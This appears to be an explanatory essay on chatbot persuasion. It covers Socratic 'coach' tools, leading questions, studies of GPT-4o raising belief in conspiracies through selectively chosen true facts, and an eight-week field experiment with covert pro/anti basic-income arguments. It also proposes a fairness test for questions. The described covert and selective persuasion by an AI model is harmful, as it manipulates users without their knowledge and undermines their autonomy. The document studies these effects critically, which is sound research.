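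The truth still had some advantage. Arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to shift someone's belief by 40 points or more, and corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies without significantly weakening its arguments against them. But even in the most accurate conversations, the chatbot could raise belief in a theory by choosing true facts that looked suspicious and leaving out the context.

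These results don't show that questions are safer. In Meyer and colleagues' study, writing down reservations weakened conspiracy beliefs and ordinary beliefs about food by similar amounts. The researchers point out that a chatbot that states no facts can't invent any, which is an advantage, but they also warn that someone could use the same method to make people doubt true claims. A chatbot can mislead without stating anything false, by choosing which doubts to raise or which facts to mention.

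### Leading questions

A leading question suggests its own answer. The crudest kind contains a disputed claim, as in "Why do you trust a website that has lied before?" A series of questions can also be leading if each is fair by itself but all favor the same conclusion.

Chip's instructions are of the second kind. They tell it to guide people towards contradictions in their beliefs and to challenge their assumptions. Its listed steps include asking about reservations and evidence against the belief, but not about what would make the person more certain. At the end, it sums up the conversation and highlights any willingness to reconsider. Chip never says that a theory is false, but an attentive user could easily guess what its designers think.

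This may be acceptable for the claim that school shootings are staged. It is harder to defend for some other statements on the list, such as the claim that a "deep state" operates without oversight, which is too vague to be simply true or false. Meyer and colleagues argue that reflection respects people's autonomy and avoids manipulation, but that depends on whether users can see what conclusion the questions are leading them toward.

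A little evidence suggests that questions can persuade people without seeming persuasive. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied debates between people and an LLM. It reports that the model's questions about sources were the strategy most likely to come before a change in the person's position, but that people rated its personal stories as the most persuasive. The analysis focused on people who had changed their minds and compared what the model happened to say, so it doesn't prove that the questions caused the change.

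A neutral manner might also make people less wary. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had reason to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive. A chatbot that only asks questions gives people less reason to suspect bias, even if it is biased.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment on how much a chatbot can change the political views of people who don't know it is trying to persuade them. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 registered voters used it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some participants got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever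 the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller, three-question measure, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth the size of the open one.

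The covert arguments were rare and short. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. When the chatbot did bring it up, it typically spent 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation.

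This is reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into answers about recipes or travel plans. It is only indirect evidence about Socratic tools, because Velez and colleagues tested inserted arguments, not leading questions. People who use a coach have also chosen to spend the whole conversation on the belief, so the main obstacle to covert persuasion in the experiment wouldn't protect them.

In a more relevant side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a smaller effect remained three weeks later. A slant can therefore change people's attitudes toward the subject they are discussing. Whether it could do so through questions alone remains untested.

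People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A slanted question might be harder to notice than a slanted statement.

### A test for fair questions

A simple test of a question is whether the tool would also ask it about a true claim that someone believes for similar reasons. "How do you know?" passes this test, but "What are they hiding from you?" probably fails.

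The made-up questions below are about the claim that Canadian wildfires are becoming less of a problem. The leading questions in the last two rows resemble Chip's.

| Leading question | What is wrong with it | Fairer question |
|---|---|---|
| Isn't it convenient to count fires and ignore the area burned? | It accuses someone of dishonesty | What would you measure to see whether fires are becoming less of a problem? |
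| What reservations do you have about this claim? | It assumes there are some | What makes you more sure of this, and what makes you less sure? |
| How would you react to records that contradicted you? | It considers evidence on only one side | What could the records show that would change how sure you are, in either direction? |

Researchers could apply the test to a whole conversation. They could give a chatbot pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, and show its questions to people who aren't told which claims are true. If they can guess which claims the chatbot treats as false, its questions imply a verdict. The claims would need to be unfamiliar, or people could guess from what they already know.

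LFTutor would probably fail because it has instructions to maintain that the passage is flawed. That matters little for practice on established examples, but it would be a serious problem in a tool for reading the news.

The test has limits. A tool shouldn't ask exactly the same questions about every claim, because a claim with no source needs a question about sourcing that a claim with three good sources may not. Fair questions can also weaken true beliefs, so a tool that passes would still need a test of whether it helps people tell true claims from false ones.

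A chatbot designed to change people's minds can tell them so. When Costello and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, belief in the theory still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than the 10.9-point drop without a warning.
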